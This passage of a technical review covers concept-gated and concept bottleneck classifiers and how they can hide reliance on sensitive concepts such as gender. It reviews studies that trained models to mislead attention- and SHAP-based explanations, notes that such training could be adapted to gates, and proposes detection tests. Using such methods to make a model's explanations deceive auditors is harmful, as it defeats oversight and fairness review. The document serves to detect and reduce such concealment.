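| Task | Accuracy with gender words hidden | Normal training: accuracy, attention on gender words | With the penalty: accuracy, attention on gender words |
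|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | 93.3% | 96.4%, 50.3% | 96.4%, 0.08% |
| Man or woman | 63.3% | 100%, 96.8% | 100%, less than 0.000001% |

Attention to gender words almost disappeared, but accuracy stayed well above what the model could achieve without those words. The method did not always work. On film reviews with an irrelevant sentence attached, the recurrent network's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61% when the penalty discouraged attention to the review itself. BERT, a larger language model, stayed above 90%.

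The models relied on gender in ways that their attention weights didn't show, and a gated classifier could do something similar. The recurrent network copied information about gender into its representations of neighbouring words before applying attention. When Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on gender words to zero in the man-or-woman task, the network still classified over 99% of the texts correctly. A simpler model couldn't pass information between words. Instead, its vectors for gender words became much larger, which compensated for their small attention weights, much as a large weight can compensate for a small gate. Setting the attention to zero reduced this model's accuracy to about 50%.

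The altered explanations also misled people. Three graduate students each judged 50 predictions from the normal model and thought that gender had influenced 66% of them, compared with 0% for the model trained with the penalty. They rated the penalized model's explanations 2.67 out of 4 for how well they captured the reasons for its predictions, and the normal model's 3.00.

Earlier critics of attention as an explanation had changed the attention weights of trained models and found that predictions often stayed the same. Pruthi and colleagues replied that nobody would rely on weights the model never produced, so they changed the training instead. In parallel work, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models whose attention differed as much as possible from the original model's. That attention usually settled on a single uninformative word, and student raters gave those explanations the lowest possible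 rating, 1.00. They found explanations that hid a few chosen words much more convincing.

In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) hid models' use of sensitive features, such as gender and age, from six explanation methods applied after training. They retrained finished models with a penalty on how much the loss changed when the sensitive feature changed slightly. On census data about income, gender's average rank by the popular method SHAP moved from 4.5 to 12.0, close to last.

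A classifier can rely on a concept whose gate is closed because a small change to the concept can have little or no effect while a large one changes the prediction. Suppose a model codes gender as 0 or 1 and its output is σ(20 · (gender − 0.5)). The slope is about 0.001 at both 0 and 1, so gender seems irrelevant for every person in the data. But changing it from 0 to 1 moves the output from almost 0 to almost 1. In the same way, a hard gate on one concept can hide another concept whose score controls the gate.

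The concealment lowered test accuracy by 2.2 to 5.8 points, depending on the dataset and feature. When the concealed feature was gender in the income data, about one prediction in ten changed. The altered models were still more accurate than models trained with the sensitive feature held constant, which suggests that they kept using it. Dimanov and colleagues found no consistent effect on six measures of fairness. Some models became fairer and others less fair, although the feature looked unimportant in all of them.

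Later work extended both concerns. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) found that misleading explanations that make an unfair model look fair can hold up on new cases and transfer to other models. Parisini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lai and colleagues, which found that leakage in concept models can make it easier to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the prediction.

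Neither attention weights nor the six explanation methods are concept gates, so these experiments don't show how much accuracy a gated classifier would keep under the same treatment. But the training method would be easy to adapt to gates, because the usual penalty on open gates already rewards low values for every concept, and a developer could apply a much stronger penalty to "identity mention" alone. That gate would close, but the label loss would still reward the model for using the identity mention in any other way it could.

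## How can hidden reliance be detected and reduced?

A researcher can test whether a prediction depends on a concept by changing the concept's value and measuring how far the logit moves. In a gated model, a test that holds the gates fixed during this change can't detect a concept that affects the prediction by opening another concept's gate.

### Ablation before and after the gate

Ablation sets a concept's score to zero or a reference value and recomputes the prediction. Ablating after the gate zeroes the gated score, g_j(x) · c_j(x), and leaves every other gate unchanged. Ablating before the gate zeroes the raw score, c_j(x), and recomputes all the gates.

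In the toy toxicity classifier, an identity mention opens the insult gate while its own gate stays at 0. Ablating the identity mention concept after its gate replaces 0 with 0, so the logit does not change. Ablating it before the gate lowers the logit by 1.06, from 0.23 to −0.83.

A difference between the two results shows that the concept affects the prediction through the gates. The size of the difference depends on the reference value. If the researcher sets "identity mention" to a typical score of 0.1 instead of 0, the change is 0.91. The before-gate test can also miss reliance. If either "identity mention" or a near-copy such as "religion" is enough to open the insult gate, removing one changes little, so the researcher has to remove both together.

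Ranjbar and colleagues ablated concepts after the gate. Ablating them before the gate would take little compute on their text classifiers, because the adapters read the Transformer's hidden states without changing them. A researcher could store the raw scores once and repeat only the small calculations that follow. However, each layer's gates read only that layer's scores, so the researcher would have to remove an identity concept from every layer that has one. On the Qwen version, ablating before the gate would reveal nothing more than ablating after it, because the gates read the hidden state.

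Parveen and Zia ran similar tests on image patches, first with the gates fixed and then with the gates recomputed. Before switching off parts of the gating one at a time, they checked that their modified code reproduced the original model's output exactly. Anyone who edits a model's computation by hand needs this check, because a programming error can look like hidden reliance.

### Testing the gate pattern

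One test for gate leakage is to train a new classifier on the gate values alone. On the CUB bird photographs, this classifier would predict the species from a list of which attributes have open gates and which have closed ones.

High accuracy would show that the gate pattern identifies the species, but this isn't necessarily a fault, because a gate that opens whenever its own concept's score is high repeats information from that score. The researcher therefore needs a second classifier that receives all the ungated scores and a third that receives both the scores and the gates. If the third does clearly better than the second, the gates probably contain information that the scores don't. The second classifier should be flexible enough to use the scores fully, because a weak one could produce the same result.

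This test can't show that the model's own head uses the information. For that, a researcher can keep the head and give one input the gates of another:

logit = b + Σ_j w_j · g_j(x′) · c_j(x)

Here x supplies the concept scores and x′ supplies the gates. In the toy classifier, suppose x is the comment without an identity mention and x′ is the same comment with one. The logit of x is −0.83 with its own gates and 0.23 with the gates of x′. Since 0.23 is exactly the logit of x′, the gates account for the whole difference between the two comments' logits.

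Swapping gates between photographs of different species with nearly the same concept scores shows how often the prediction changes to the species the gates came from. This is more informative than swapping gates at random, which would lower accuracy even in a model without hidden reliance, because a gull photograph given a woodpecker's gates loses the concepts that matter for gulls.

Both tests are proposals. Panousis and Marcos, whose gates read the whole image, don't report either test for their bird classifiers, and Ranjbar and colleagues don't report either for text. The gate-only classifier would be easy to add to either study.

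### Pairs of inputs that differ in one concept

Changing the input itself can reveal reliance on a concept through any route, including other concepts' scores and paths around the concept layer. A researcher writes two versions of a comment that differ only in the concept of interest, runs the whole model on both, and compares the logits. Ranjbar and colleagues did this for their toxicity model by replacing one identity term with another.

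Replacing one identity term with another tests whether the model treats groups differently, while removing the term tests whether mentioning a group at all affects the prediction. If "Catholic" and "Muslim" both give an identity score of 0.7 in the toy classifier, swapping them doesn't change the logit, but removing the mention changes it by 1.06.

Editing a text rarely changes only one concept. Removing "as a Catholic" from a comment also makes it shorter and less personal, so some of the change in the prediction may have nothing to do with religion. Removing an equally long neutral phrase, such as "as a commuter", gives a baseline. Averaging the absolute changes keeps positive and negative shifts from cancelling out.

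Comparing the two versions in a pair shows that the model relies on a concept, but not how. Swapping only the gates between the versions, and then only the scores, helps to identify whether the concept affects the prediction through the gates, the scores or both.

| Test | Effects through gates that read scores | Effects through gates that read the input | Effects through another concept's score | Status |
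|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation after the gate | Misses | Misses | Misses | Run on gated text classifiers |
| Ablation before the gate | Detects | Misses | Misses | Run only in a similar form, on patch gates |
| Gate swap | Detects | Detects | Misses | Proposal |
| Paired inputs | Detects | Detects | Detects | Run on gated text classifiers, with identity terms replaced but not removed |

### Wrong values, right values and retraining

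Entering false concept values is a quick test of whether the head uses the concept layer at all. According to *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), a model that bypasses its bottleneck should respond less to both corrections and deliberate errors. The paper's model lost more accuracy than a concept embedding model when every concept value was wrong, which is evidence that it bypassed its concepts less.

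Results from substituting correct concept values are harder to interpret. When Parveen and Zia replaced their model's predicted concepts with radiologists' ratings, the chance of ranking a malignant nodule above a benign one rose from about 0.84 to 0.893 after five replacements, then fell to 0.890 after the sixth. In one of the five groups of patients, the model did better with its own scores than with the radiologists' ratings. Leakage or an unusual set of ratings could explain this, but Parveen and Zia couldn't tell which.

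Another test is to remove a concept and retrain the model. If accuracy stays about the same, other concepts can replace the missing one, as Tong and colleagues found when they removed concepts associated with gender. This shows what a new model can learn from the remaining data, which may differ from what the original model used. Parveen and Zia's retraining tests on image patches have the same limitation, because they trained a new classifier after each removal. They also used only one random starting point for each classifier.

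### Limiting what a gate reads

The most direct way to make hidden reliance easier to find is to compute the gates from the concept scores alone. The logit then depends only on those scores, so a researcher can find any effect through the gates by overwriting scores and recomputing the logit. Setting each gate by a threshold on its own concept's score is stricter, because no concept can then open another's gate.

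If a gate needs the whole input, training the head on random gate patterns, as REAL-X does for features, keeps the head from learning to treat the gate pattern as a code for the class.

It is unclear how much these limits reduce accuracy. Ranjbar and colleagues used gates that read scores for classification and gates that read hidden states for filling in verbs, so they did not test the two designs on the same task. Parveen and Zia's lung model gives a rough comparison for patches. With gates that cut off closed patches completely, it ranked nodules as well as an ungated version (0.843 for both), but only because the gates had learned from nodule outlines for half of the training patients. Without the outlines, the figure was 0.804.

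None of these limits prevents concept leakage in the scores themselves.

### Penalising extra information in the scores

An ordinary concept loss rewards a score for predicting its concept, but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a penalty for the second problem and call the result a Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty works out as

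γ/2 · (score − target)²

where the score is the raw number before conversion to a probability, γ sets the penalty's strength, and the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Suppose two comments both contain an insult, but the one that mentions a religion scores 3.8 and the other 3.0. An ordinary concept loss slightly prefers 3.8, because it is the more confident correct answer. The new penalty charges 0.32γ for it and nothing for 3.0. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score, which makes small differences hard for the head to use.

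To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some attributes out of the vocabulary and estimated how much information the model's representation contained about them beyond what the concept labels provided. The table gives this extra information as a percentage of the total uncertainty about the missing attributes. In each pair, the first figure is for an ordinary concept bottleneck and the second for the strongest penalty.

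| Dataset | Information about missing attributes | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (drawn scenes) | 18.1% → 0% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% → 17.6% | 84.8% → 84.8% | 73.8% → 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% → 2.4% | 96.3% → 95.8% | 77.6% → 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animal photographs) | 1.4% → 0.7% | 98.1% → 97.6% | 91.1% → 88.7% |

The penalty worked completely on the drawn scenes but hardly at all on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that full removal is difficult on varied images. They also argue that the drop in label accuracy isn't a defect, because the ordinary model got part of its accuracy from information outside its concepts.

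The drawn scenes also show that a leakage measure can miss the leakage a prediction depends on. The label was the object's shape, but the measure covered only two missing attributes, the colours of the floor and wall. At the weakest penalty, the measure fell from 18.1% to 2.5%, yet the model still named every shape correctly. The concepts didn't include shape, so the scores must still have contained information about it.

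The penalty needs a concept label for every training example, so it can't be used with models like that of Ranjbar and colleagues, who name their concepts only after training. Any faults in the labels, such as those that majority voting introduces on CUB, also affect the penalty.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise I(X; C), all the information that the concept scores C carry about the input X. Their loss also rewards scores that predict the concepts and the label. The reward for predicting the label could preserve leaked information, because that information helps to predict it.

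Galliamov and colleagues report less leakage with the penalty. They measured it with an impurity score, which compares how well each concept's representation predicts the other concepts with how well its true labels do. On CUB, the penalty lowered the score of a jointly trained bottleneck from 4.69 to 2.01, while label accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7%. When they removed the most useful half of the concepts, impurity was 16.29 without the penalty and 13.26 with it. The penalty still helped, but leakage was far higher than with the full vocabulary.

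Two findings give reason to doubt that the penalty works as intended. Galliamov and colleagues found that penalised bottlenecks retained more information about the input than ordinary ones did, although the penalty is meant to reduce it. They suggest that ordinary training discards useful information as well as noise. The impurity score is also an imperfect measure of leakage. In the lung models of Parveen and Zia, between 54% and 60% of its squared value came from how poorly each concept's features predicted their own concept. A model can therefore improve its score by detecting its concepts better, without leaking less.

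Neither group tested relevance gates. Even with cleaned scores, a gate that reads the whole input could pass on the same information, and the label loss would still reward this.

### Removing concepts and retraining on reweighted data

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, start from concepts that a person has judged irrelevant. In Waterbirds, one of their datasets, seabirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. A classifier can do well on average by recognising the background, so they measure accuracy on the group it classifies worst, such as seabirds over land.

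Six people reviewed the concepts and removed those that described the background. After ordinary retraining, other background concepts entered the five most important for each class. "Water" replaced "harbor" and "lake" for waterbirds, and "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree" for landbirds.

Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, continues to score the removed concepts on the training images and uses those scores to change the data. It trains a small classifier to tell real pairs of background scores and labels from pairs with shuffled labels. If η is the estimated probability that a pair is shuffled, the image gets the weight

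u = η / (1 − η)

A seabird over water is a typical real pair, so η might be 0.2 and the weight 0.25. A seabird over land looks more like a shuffled pair, so η might be 0.8 and the weight 4. The model then learns mostly from images in which the background doesn't reveal the class. CBDebug also blends pictures of removed concepts into some of the low-weight images, such as bamboo into a photograph of a seabird over water.

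The table shows worst-group accuracy for two kinds of ungated model. PIP-Net uses image patches as concepts, and Post-hoc CBM uses phrases scored by CLIP. MetaShift is another dataset with a known shortcut.

| Treatment | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Concepts removed | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
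| Removed, ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Removed, reweighting only | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| Removed, full CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removal alone made Post-hoc CBM much worse. Enouen and Galhotra think its small vocabulary had left it dependent on the background. Reweighting accounts for most of its later recovery, though the model's Waterbirds results varied by about 16 percentage points between sessions.

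CBDebug could be adapted to a gated toxicity classifier. The classifier could keep scoring "identity mention" after closing that concept's gate and use the score to reweight the comments. But CBDebug treats a concept as irrelevant for every class and input, whereas an identity mention matters in some comments.

### A gate added as a correction

Ranjbar and colleagues tried to use gates themselves to reduce hidden reliance. They added 280 global multipliers to their finished toxicity model, and nobody had to specify which concepts concerned identity. The training objective balanced agreement with the original model against fewer false alarms on comments that mention a group and smaller changes in the prediction when one identity term replaced another.

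The results include three versions of AUC, the chance that the model ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one. BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments without an identity mention to harmless comments with one. BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) does the reverse. Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the group.

| Measure | Before | After |
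|---|---|---|
| Mean shift in the logit when identity terms are swapped | 0.448 | 0.236 |
| Shift exceeded by one swap in ten | 1.096 | 0.587 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.905 | 0.934 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.970 | 0.951 |
| Subgroup AUC | 0.895 | 0.892 |
| F1 on the main toxicity label | 0.708 | 0.698 |

The mean shift nearly halved, but this doesn't prove that the model has stopped relying on identity. Halving every weight and bias in a classifier would also halve the shift, without changing how it ranks comments. Rescaling can't be the whole explanation here, because BPSN AUC rose and rescaling doesn't change any AUC. But we can't tell how much of the smaller shift is due to scale without knowing the overall spread of the logits.

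The three AUCs suggest, however, that the corrected model may still rely on identity mentions, by subtracting a roughly fixed amount from the toxicity score of every comment that contains one. A model that did exactly this would have a higher BPSN AUC, a lower BNSP AUC and the same subgroup AUC, and the corrected model comes close to this pattern. It raises fewer false alarms, but it is no better at telling toxic from harmless comments about a group.

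The training objective also targeted the shift directly, so the shift is a weak test of whether the correction extends to other kinds of change. Replacing one group with another can't detect whether the model responds to any mention of a group. Some reliance clearly remains, since a shift of 0.587 is enough to raise a probability from 0.50 to 0.64. The correction leaves the frozen gates and concept scores unchanged. Ranjbar and colleagues describe it as a trade-off that doesn't eliminate bias.

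### What to report about a gated model

An outsider can check a claim that a gated model ignores a concept only if its developers publish enough detail to repeat the tests:

- what each gate reads, and whether the model recomputes its gates after someone overwrites a score;
- every path from the input to the label that avoids the concept scores;
- the cut-off for listing a concept, and the combined contribution of the concepts left out;
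- whether ablation took place before or after the gate, what value replaced the score, and which concepts the researchers removed together;
- how well the gate pattern predicts the label, alone and in addition to the full scores;
- the change in the logit when a concept is removed from the input as well as when it is replaced, next to the normal spread of logits;
- each concept's accuracy on inputs from the actual task, and the accuracy of the trained head when it receives true concept values.

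Developers should also set the pass criteria before running the tests. Parveen and Zia did this for their final model and published every verdict, including the failures.
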